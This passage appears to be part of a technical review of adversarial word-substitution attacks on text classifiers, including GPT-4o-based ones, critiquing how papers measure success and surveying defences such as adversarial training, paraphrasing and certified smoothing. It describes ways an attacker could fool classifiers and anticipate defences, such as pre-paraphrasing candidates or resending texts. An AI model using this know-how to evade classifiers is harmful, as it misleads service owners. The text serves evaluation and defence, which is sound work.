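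A breakdown of the label changes by type would be more useful than the total. Suppose an attack changes the labels of 45 texts out of 100. Of those changes, 25 are between "negative" and "very negative" or between "positive" and "very positive", 12 are into or out of "neutral", and 8 are between a positive label and a negative one. The attack then reverses the sentiment label only 8% of the time, and this is the rate that matters to an attacker who wants complaints classified as praise. None of the VDBA, CEMA and TDOA papers gives such a breakdown.

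### Two controls that are missing

VDBA's substitute models may contribute less than its design implies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one-hot vectors worked nearly as well as a language model's embeddings, and five victim texts were enough to change 27% to 45% of the labels.

One explanation is that the substitutes learn something about the task even from poor clusters. Another is that replacing several words in a short text often changes its label, whichever words the attacker picks. Two controls would help distinguish these explanations.

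In the first, the researcher shuffles the cluster numbers among the texts before training the substitutes and changes nothing else. The substitutes get the same texts and the same number of training updates, but their labels contain no information. In the second, the researcher uses no substitute and replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the text is as far from the original as VDBA's version of the same text. Matching the distance for each text is better than matching the average distance, because an attack might make large changes to a few texts and small ones to the rest.

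The rates below are invented, and show three ways the controls could turn out.

| Version of the attack | Clusters matter | Any substitute will do | Labels are fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDBA as published | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Shuffled cluster numbers | 24% | 43% | 43% |
| Random synonyms, equal similarity | 20% | 20% | 41% |

Both controls are needed to identify the middle case, where shuffling makes little difference but random synonyms do much worse. The substitute would then be finding influential words without having learned anything from the clusters, perhaps because its language model already gives some words more weight than others. The attack would still work, but an attacker could skip the clustering.

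The experiment would need only an ordinary amount of data. With 2,000 texts, the gap between rates of 45% and 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a true gap of five points would usually be detectable. However, a substitute trained on shuffled labels may rarely produce the drop of 0.35 that VDBA requires. The fairest solution is to remove that requirement from both versions and send the best candidate each time.

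None of the three papers reports either control. CEMA's random deletion resembles the second, but it damages spelling instead of swapping synonyms, and its similarity isn't matched to the attack's. Some evidence suggests that VDBA's training matters. At roughly equal similarity, substitutes trained on all the SST5 sentences beat those trained on five by about 22 points against RoBERTa. But the larger set also brings about 70 times as many training updates, and testing whether the clusters helped would require shuffling the labels.

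### How a changed meaning can pass a similarity threshold

Wang and colleagues write that high similarity ensures that an altered text keeps its true label. A simple model of an embedding shows why it can't guarantee this. Suppose each word has its own vector, all the vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, and the embedding of a text is their sum. If an attacker replaces k of n different words with unrelated ones, the cosine between the two texts is

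sim = (n − k) / n

Replacing one word out of ten gives a cosine of 0.90. VDBA's threshold of 0.85 lets an attacker replace three words in a 20-word sentence, or 30 in a 200-word review, with unrelated words. The cosine is the same whether the attacker replaces "the" or the only word that expresses the opinion.

Real embeddings are better than this because a language model uses context. But words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so "good" and "bad" may have fairly similar vectors, and swapping them can reduce similarity less than using a harmless but unusual synonym would.

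Cosine similarities from different papers are not comparable either. VDBA and TDOA use embeddings from the language model T5, while Na and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder, so Q-FAKER's 0.75 and VDBA's 0.95 are on different scales. VDBA also uses its similarity score to choose which altered text to send, and selecting for a score makes it look better.

Looking at the replacements directly is more revealing. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) describes a procedure that first works out the sense in which a sentence uses a word, then looks the word up in WordNet, a dictionary of synonym groups. It sorts each replacement into one of five types. For "hit" in "The film was a hit", they might be:

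| Type of replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | success |
| Synonym in another sense | blow |
| Another form of the same word | hits |
| Opposite | flop |
| Anything else | chair |

Most people would call only the first a synonym substitution. The study found that common ways of generating replacements produce a large share of invalid words, and the usual automatic filters miss many of them.

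### What readers make of the altered texts

The results of human evaluations vary widely with the task readers are given. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, readers rated grammar, assigned labels, and judged whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Two native English speakers completed each task, using examples made from 100 test sentences per dataset.

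*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues against asking raters whether two sentences are "similar". Sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning, as in "We had a lovely evening" and "We had a dreadful evening". The paper proposes asking whether an edit preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accepting the edit only if the average rating reaches a set threshold. After the researchers used human ratings to set stricter limits on meaning and grammar for existing attacks, success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points.

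Asking readers for the label is another good test, if they also label the originals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) compares the two sets of labels, so that a text the readers would have misjudged anyway does not count against the attack. It also measures whether readers suspect that someone has altered a text, and separates grammatical errors introduced by the attack from those already present. The paper surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing attacks are impractical wherever people check the texts.

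Some attacks do much better. For *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowd workers judged 100 altered texts from each dataset. On IMDB film reviews, their accuracy was only 2% lower than on the originals. The workers also rated the similarity of two identical texts, which shows what score a perfect match receives. The researchers suspected that the length of the film reviews made it harder for workers to tell whether two were identical. Length may also help preserve the label, since a long review usually gives its opinion more than once.

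*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) is at the other extreme. Human judges decided that 7% of its altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense, although the automatic scores had suggested otherwise. The researchers attribute this to a language model that filled gaps with plausible words, including opposites, and to a step that deleted words. The result is close to a worst case, since the attack had the lowest human scores in its round of the evaluation, and 96% of the judged texts were aimed at a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have forced larger edits.

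Language models can replace human readers, but they can also be fooled. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label original texts and versions altered by five attacks. On short film reviews, it correctly labeled 91.5% of the originals and between 60.6% and 66.2% of the altered versions. On news items, it correctly labeled 89.4% of the originals, and three of the attacks lowered its accuracy to between 75.5% and 82.1%. Changing a few words seems less likely to change the topic of a news item than the opinion in a one-sentence review.

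Cosine similarity was also not very informative for the film reviews. LBA's altered texts had clearly higher similarity scores than those from the other four attacks, but GPT-4o labeled 66.2% of them correctly, almost the same as the 66.1% for the best of the other attacks.

The estimate in "What a few queries to the victim model add" that about 60% of LBA's attacks succeed and keep the correct label does not correct for GPT-4o's mistakes on the original texts. Dividing GPT-4o's accuracy on the attacked texts (66.2%) by its accuracy on the originals (91.5%) gives 72%. Multiplying this by LBA's success rate of 90.7% raises the estimate to about 66%.

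The readers should judge successful texts rather than all altered texts, because the unsuccessful ones are more likely to have kept their meaning. The sample also has to be large enough. When four readers labelled Q-FAKER's texts for Na and colleagues, accuracy was lower than on the originals by two points for one dataset and three for the other. With 200 judgements for each version, the two-point difference has a standard error of almost four points even if all the judgements are independent, so the true fall could be anywhere from zero to close to ten points.

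Na and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to compare Q-FAKER's texts with CT-GAT's. It judged that Q-FAKER's preserved the meaning better in 95 of 166 cases. This comparison only shows which attack did better, so both could have changed the meaning badly.

### Whether a small loss of similarity is a fair price

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that VDBA doesn't have the highest similarity scores, but argue that the loss is worthwhile because it is very small and the attack needs no information about the victim model. In the TDOA paper, Wang and colleagues also argue that a large rise in success justifies losing 0.01 of similarity.

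This is reasonable as a comparison between attacks. The attacks with the highest similarity often changed fewer labels, so it is fairer to compare VDBA with the next most successful attack in each of its eight main comparisons. VDBA had the higher similarity in six of them and was behind by 0.004 or less in the other two, so its lead in success rate over those attacks does not come from heavier editing.

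The argument is weaker as a defence of the success rate itself, because it assumes that a small loss of similarity means a small loss of meaning. Whether a 0.01 drop in cosine similarity is acceptable depends on how many more texts lose their original label, which cosine similarity does not measure. A few readers could measure this by labelling a hundred successful adversarial texts from each version of the attack. None of the VDBA, CEMA and TDOA papers includes a human evaluation.

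### Rivals with too few queries

An attack can also look good because the test gave competing attacks little chance to succeed. Wang and colleagues gave the attacks they compared with VDBA access to probabilities and gradients, but allowed them at most 35 queries per text. Ranking the words in a 20-word sentence by deleting each in turn takes 21 queries, which leaves 14 for trying synonyms.

The TDOA paper gives results for many of the same attacks with higher query counts, apparently against the same type of victim model. The table compares their success rates against DistilBERT on SST5 sentences.

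| Attack | Success in the VDBA paper | Queries per text | Success in the TDOA paper | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 30.36% | 31.5 | 79.1% | 40.3 |
| BAE | 42.71% | 21.4 | 52.5% | 24.3 |
| CT-GAT | 29.37% | 20.9 | 42.3% | 26.3 |
| Leap | 32.55% | 9.8 | 41.4% | 53.9 |
| FD | 25.20% | 12.6 | 40.5% | 68.1 |
| HQA-attack | 46.11% | 29.3 | 37.5% | 34.2 |

TextBugger went from far below VDBA's 52.08% to far above it with nine more queries per text. It also edited the texts more heavily, which lowered similarity from 0.978 to 0.952, still slightly above VDBA's 0.950. HQA-attack did worse with more queries, so the cap can't explain every difference in results, and the two sets of tests must differ in other ways.

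The cap of 35 can be justified because the other attacks still get more queries than VDBA, which uses none, and because some services do limit queries. But the comparison only shows which attack is best when nobody can make more than a few dozen queries per text. It doesn't show that VDBA is stronger in general. The VDBA paper refers to results without the cap, but the appendix that should contain them seems to be missing from the posted version.

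Na and colleagues set a tighter limit of ten queries in their main comparison. TextFooler failed completely on the spam and sensitive-information datasets, where the shortest texts average 22 words, because it ran out of queries before it could rank the words. A second comparison allowed up to 20 queries, which is still too few for a 22-word text. A success rate of zero under these limits is therefore weak evidence of how well TextFooler works.

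In attacks on language models, VDBA was compared only with CT-GAT. On GPT-4o, VDBA changed 27.65% of labels on Emotion and 35.37% on SST5, while CT-GAT changed 16.15% and 20.23%. In the CEMA tests, random deletion changed 14.20% and 15.33% of GPT-4o's labels on the same datasets. The prompts differed, but CT-GAT seems to have done only a little better than random deletion, so outperforming it is weak evidence of a strong attack.

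### What VDBA improved by 52.08%

The figure that the VDBA paper's abstract calls an improvement is the attack's success rate on SST5 against DistilBERT. HQA-attack had the next highest rate, 46.11%, so the actual improvement was 5.97 percentage points, the largest in the eight comparisons below.

| Victim texts | Victim model | VDBA | Next best attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
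| SST5 | DistilBERT | 52.08% | HQA-attack, 46.11% | 5.97 |
| SST5 | RoBERTa | 45.03% | PSO, 41.50% | 3.53 |
| Emotion | DistilBERT | 43.15% | Leap, 40.58% | 2.57 |
| Emotion | RoBERTa | 42.05% | PSO, 37.65% | 4.40 |
| TREC6 | DistilBERT | 42.80% | HotFlip, 38.80% | 4.00 |
| TREC6 | RoBERTa | 43.60% | Leap, 39.79% | 3.81 |
| AG News | DistilBERT | 46.33% | TextBugger, 43.71% | 2.62 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 41.51% | FD, 39.78% | 1.73 |

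The average difference is 3.6 points, but some of the individual differences could be chance. TREC6 has only 500 test questions, so a four-point gap there is not much larger than its standard error of about three points. The 5.97-point lead on SST5 is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real under the 35-query cap.

Some of the success rates reported for VDBA's rivals may have been copied by mistake. FD, HotFlip and TextBugger have the same rates against RoBERTa on SST5 as against DistilBERT on Emotion (22.30%, 29.00% and 20.85%), and three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the SST5 figures are the wrong ones, one of these methods might have done better than PSO, and VDBA's lead over its best rival could be smaller than the 3.53 points it has over PSO.

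The CEMA paper is not an independent check. For SST5 sentences and classifiers trained on them, Wang and colleagues list the same eight competing attacks with almost identical success rates and query totals, so they seem to have reused the same runs. Any mistake in those runs would affect the claims that both attacks beat earlier methods, though a small mistake would not erase CEMA's lead on SST5, which is 27 points over HQA-attack against DistilBERT.

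## Testing and defending a classifier

Many services limit queries, return only labels and keep their training data secret, but these measures do not stop VDBA, which uses no queries, outputs or training data. Defences that change the classifier or its input are more effective. In published tests, adversarial training roughly halved VDBA's success rate, and paraphrasing the input reduced TDOA's by 13% to 48%. But the results do not show how much accuracy the classifiers lost on ordinary texts, and the attacker in these tests did not prepare for the defence.

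### What query limits and secrecy still do

Query limits work best against attacks that refine each text separately, such as LBA. They are much less effective against CEMA, which uses only a few queries in total for all its texts.

Limiting repeated attempts may be more useful than limiting queries in general, since TDOA was much more effective when it tried five versions of each text. A service can prevent most of that improvement by treating near-copies of a rejected message as the same message.

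Hiding the probabilities disables attacks such as TextFooler and DeepWordBug, but not hard-label attacks or CE Attack, which prompts a language model for its confidence. The owner of a language-model classifier should therefore discard everything in the model's answer except a label from the permitted list, because the rest of the answer may reveal the model's confidence.

Keeping the training data secret prevents an attacker from training a near copy of the classifier. But VDBA's results with related public texts suggest that secrecy helps less when similar data is public.

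### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data, each with its original's label, so that the classifier learns to ignore the alterations. In the VDBA paper, Wang and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on Emotion and SST5, altered texts with five attack methods, and trained the classifiers on the original and altered texts together. VDBA's success rate fell from 46.20% to 23.85% on Emotion and from 49.81% to 22.27% on SST5.

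The five methods were BAE, FD, HotFlip, PSO and TextBugger, the same five that VDBA runs on its substitutes. The training data therefore contained the kinds of edits the attack would make, but a real attacker might use others. To measure how much this matters, an owner could train on examples from four of the methods and run VDBA with only the fifth. For comparison, the owner should run the same single-method attack on the undefended classifier, because VDBA succeeds less often with one method than with five.

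Results from related models suggest that protection against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rank search results or score language models' answers. Training these models against HotFlip's word changes did not reliably protect them against inserted content, and sometimes made them more vulnerable to it. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection. *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla sentiment classifiers, provides a good layout for such tests, a grid that pairs each kind of adversarial training with each attack.

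After adversarial training, VDBA still has a success rate of 22% to 24%. This may be close to the lowest rate that adversarial training can achieve, because it is only a few points above VDBA's rate against the unrelated question classifier. Some of the remaining successes may also be texts whose meaning the attack changed, so the new label is correct.

Attacks that change a text's meaning can also put wrongly labeled examples into the training data. If an attack turns "a good film" into "an adequate film" and the example keeps the label "positive", the classifier learns to label lukewarm reviews as positive. A few people could estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the examples before training.

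In the CEMA paper, Wang and colleagues also applied adversarial training to four BERT classifiers, two for each dataset. The training weakened CEMA, but the attack remained fairly successful.

PURE, a defence described in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), does not require choosing attacks in advance. It removes the dominant directions from each text's embeddings and needs only ordinary training on the task. Its developers tested it on eight datasets with general-purpose attacks from the TextAttack library and left newer attacks to future work.

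### Warning the model or rewriting the text

Owners who cannot retrain a classifier can change what it receives. In the TDOA paper, Wang and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The first adds a warning before and after the text, telling the language model that the input may be adversarial. The second has GPT-4o paraphrase the text before the classifier sees it.

| Victim texts | Victim model | No defence | Warning | Paraphrase |
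|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| Emotion | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| SST5 | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| SST5 | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

The warning lowered attack success by only 3.5 to 6.8 points. This defence comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its own rules. Jailbreaks often contain instructions that a warned model can recognise. The sentence "Mike abhors this unpalatable food" contains no such instructions, so a warning gives the model little to look for.

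Paraphrasing did better, because it can replace an odd synonym with a common word. For example, it might change "unpalatable" back to "awful", which would bring the text close to the original sentence. Paraphrasing also reduced the share of labels that TDOA removed from the multi-label models by 26% to 47%.

Paraphrasing cannot help when an edit has changed the meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves the new meaning. That may be one reason paraphrasing helped GPT-4.1 so little on SST5. Another possible reason is that paraphrasing itself changes some labels, especially on a five-level scale.

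The effect of those changes depends on which labels the tester compares. If the tester compares the paraphrased attack's label with the original text's, every change caused by the paraphrase counts as a success for the attacker. If paraphrasing alone changed 15% of labels, the correction for random edits would lower GPT-4o's 26.5% on SST5 to about 14%. Comparing the paraphrased attack with a paraphrase of the original would avoid most of this problem, but the TDOA paper does not specify which comparison it used.

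A language model can also correct a text instead of paraphrasing it. Wang and colleagues protected CEMA's targets with CoEdIT-XXL, a text-editing model, which they prompted to improve grammar, spelling, clarity and concision. They used a similar defence against VDBA. These defences weakened both attacks but stopped neither. Correction should work better against misspellings than against synonyms, since a correctly spelled synonym may contain no error to correct. It may therefore work well against CT-GAT, which owed much of its success to misspellings.

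Other defences try to remove the alteration without generating a whole new text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes an early method that hides some of the words and lets a language model fill them in from context. This improved accuracy under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, all of which query the victim model. A later method, DiffuseDef, works on the numbers that represent the text inside the classifier. It adds random noise to them, removes it in steps, and combines several of the cleaned versions before choosing a label.

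Cleaning a text may remove something the writer meant. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) has a language model clean each text and explain its changes. In one published example, the model treated the word "hate" as an attacker's insertion, meant to reverse the sentiment. If an honest reviewer had written the word, the cleaning would have caused the kind of error that the defence is supposed to prevent. The classifier's owner could at least find such cases by reading a sample of the explanations.

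### Guarantees that do not depend on the attack

Certified robustness is a guarantee that changing up to a certain number of words cannot alter the label. The guarantee holds however the attacker found the change, so it also covers attacks that do not query the classifier. The usual method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of a text with random words hidden or deleted, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

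Suppose a text has n words and each copy keeps s of them at random. If an attacker changes d words, a copy stays the same whenever all the words it keeps are among the unchanged ones. The share of copies that the attacker can affect is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two labels, the attacker cannot change the result if the share of copies with the winning label is greater than 0.5 + Δ. For a 20-word review and copies that keep four words:

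| Words changed | Copies affected | Agreement needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | More than 70.0% |
| 2 | 36.8% | More than 86.8% |
| 3 | 50.9% | Impossible |

Keeping only two words would allow a guarantee against three changes if agreement exceeded 78.4%. That level of agreement may be hard to reach, because a classifier that sees only two words of a review will often be wrong.

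*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this method to GPT-3.5. (This is a different group from the one behind VDBA, CEMA and TDOA.) CluCERT shortens the text to its most important words, makes copies with random words replaced by synonyms, and discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed. Its guarantee covered an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2 film reviews and 3.51 on news items, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK, an earlier method that blanks out words instead of replacing them.

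CluCERT's guarantee may not hold as described. The proof assumes that hiding a changed word removes its effect on the copy, but CluCERT replaces the hidden word with a synonym. If the attacker changed "awful" to "lovely", the copy might contain "delightful", and the attacker's change would still reach the classifier. RanMASK does not have this problem. CluCERT's guarantee also applies to the shortened text, and a change to the full text could affect which words the first step keeps.

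Even if the guarantees hold, they cover fewer word changes than many attacks make. At the rates reported for short film reviews, LBA would change about three words in a 20-word review. PivotAttack would change about one, so it would stay within the guarantee more often.

A much larger guarantee might not be desirable for short reviews. The guarantee covers every possible word replacement, including "hates" for "loves", so a review guaranteed against even one replacement keeps its label when that replacement reverses the review's meaning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the guarantees are smaller for film reviews because they are short and depend on a few emotional words.

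*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words from longer texts, which can usually lose more of them and remain recognisable. Its guarantee covers inserted and deleted words as well as replacements. In tests on business reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news, the average guarantee was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a stand-in for measuring meaning.

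The CluCERT paper also tests its defence against attacks, using the language model Vicuna as the classifier. On SST-2, TextBugger succeeded 41.3% of the time and DeepWordBug 31.2%, while accuracy on unaltered texts was 91.0%. If the success rates count only texts that the model had classified correctly, accuracy under TextBugger was about 53% (0.910 × 0.587). The paper compares CluCERT with two other defences but not with an undefended model, so we can't tell from these results how much protection it adds. Both attacks normally query the victim model, so the results are weak evidence about transfer attacks.

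### The cost in accuracy and computation

The VDBA, CEMA and TDOA papers don't report how their defences affected accuracy on unaltered texts. A classifier that always output "neutral" would reduce every attack's success rate to zero, so the owner can't judge a defence by a lower success rate without also knowing the classifier's accuracy.

Huang and colleagues report that AdaptDel's accuracy on unaltered texts was at most 2% lower than that of earlier smoothing methods. But those methods may themselves reduce accuracy, so an owner deciding whether to use smoothing should compare the classifier's accuracy with and without it.

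Smoothing also takes far more computation. AdaptDel classifies 1,000 copies of a text to choose its label and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. For 2,000 texts, that is ten million classifications instead of 2,000. An owner could reduce this by using fewer copies to choose labels and calculating guarantees only for a sample of texts.

### An attacker who expects the defence

In the VDBA and TDOA tests, the attacker chose the altered texts as if the classifier had no defence. An attacker who expects paraphrasing as a defence can paraphrase the candidates first and keep only those that still fool the substitute model. This requires no queries to the victim model. SEP-Attack similarly tests whether a candidate still works after a few more synonym swaps.

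The attacker can also apply adversarial training to the substitute. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that image classifiers trained this way produced adversarial examples that transferred better than those from ordinary models. It is uncertain whether this holds for text, but an adversarially trained substitute is easy to include in a test.

Random defences also let an attacker resend the same text in the hope of getting a different paraphrase. TDOA succeeded 21.4% of the time against GPT-4o with paraphrasing on Emotion. If every text had that chance on every attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed 70% of the time (1 − 0.786⁵). The real figure is probably lower, since some texts will fail with any paraphrase. Storing and reusing the first answer for each text would stop exact repeats, but not slightly different versions.

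### A test for the owner of a classifier

An owner can measure most of these risks without waiting for an attack. The following test starts with an attacker who knows very little and adds information one piece at a time:

1. Write down what the attacker has: how many victim texts, what knowledge of the task and labels, which outputs, how many queries, and how many attempts at each text.
2. Choose at least 1,000 texts to attack, an embedding model for measuring similarity, and a fixed similarity such as 0.95.
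3. Replace random words with random synonyms until each text reaches that similarity, and record how many labels change. If the classifier is a language model, also send every unedited text twice.
4. Train substitutes on 5, 40 and all of the texts. For 5 and 40, repeat the whole attack with 20 random draws.
5. Train substitutes on related public data. Someone who has seen one victim text, but doesn't know the classifier, should choose the data.
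6. Repeat the attack with the classifier's outputs for 10 and then 100 texts, again with several draws.
7. Have people label a sample of the successful texts and their originals, in random order and without the classifier's labels.
8. Report each success rate with an interval.
9. Repeat the test with each defence, first against the same altered texts and then against an attacker who has prepared for it. Measure accuracy on unaltered texts each time.

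To keep the similarity fixed, the tester can consider only candidates with a similarity between 0.94 and 0.96 and send the one with the largest drop on the substitute. If a text has no candidate in that range, the attack on it counts as a failure.

The interval has to allow for chance in the texts attacked as well as in the texts drawn for training. If s is the standard deviation of the success rate across D draws, and p is the average success rate on n attacked texts, a slightly cautious standard error is

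√(s²/D + p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. Suppose the attack with five texts succeeds 19% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five points across 20 draws and 1,000 attacked texts. The standard error is 1.7 points, and the interval runs from 16% to 22%. This describes the average attacker. A lucky attacker might draw five texts that give a success rate of nearly 30%, so the tester should report the highest and lowest draws too.

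The results below are invented. They are for a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into three labels. Every altered review has a similarity of about 0.95 to its original.

| What the attacker has | Labels changed, with 95% interval | Changed reviews that still deserve their original label | Changed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms only | 12% (10–14%) | 50% | 6% |
| 5 victim texts | 19% (16–22%) | 58% | 11% |
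| 40 victim texts | 24% (21–27%) | 62% | 15% |
| All 1,000 victim texts | 33% (30–36%) | 70% | 23% |
| Related public reviews | 31% (28–34%) | 68% | 21% |
| 10 queries | 26% (23–29%) | 65% | 17% |
| 100 queries | 38% (35–41%) | 74% | 28% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. For this owner, the attack with public reviews matters most, because it needs nothing from the service and still causes a wrong label for 21% of reviews. A strict query limit would stop the attack with 100 queries, but the attacker could switch to public reviews and lose only seven percentage points. The owner should therefore test any defence on the public-review attack first.

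Suppose paraphrasing lowers that 21% to 12%, but only to 17% when the attacker paraphrases the candidates too. Suppose it also lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews from 90% to 88.5%. Against this attacker, the defence prevents four wrong labels per 100 altered reviews and adds 1.5 per 100 ordinary ones. If all mistakes are equally serious, the defence is worth using only when more than about 27% of reviews come from attackers. If a successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the threshold falls to about 0.4%.
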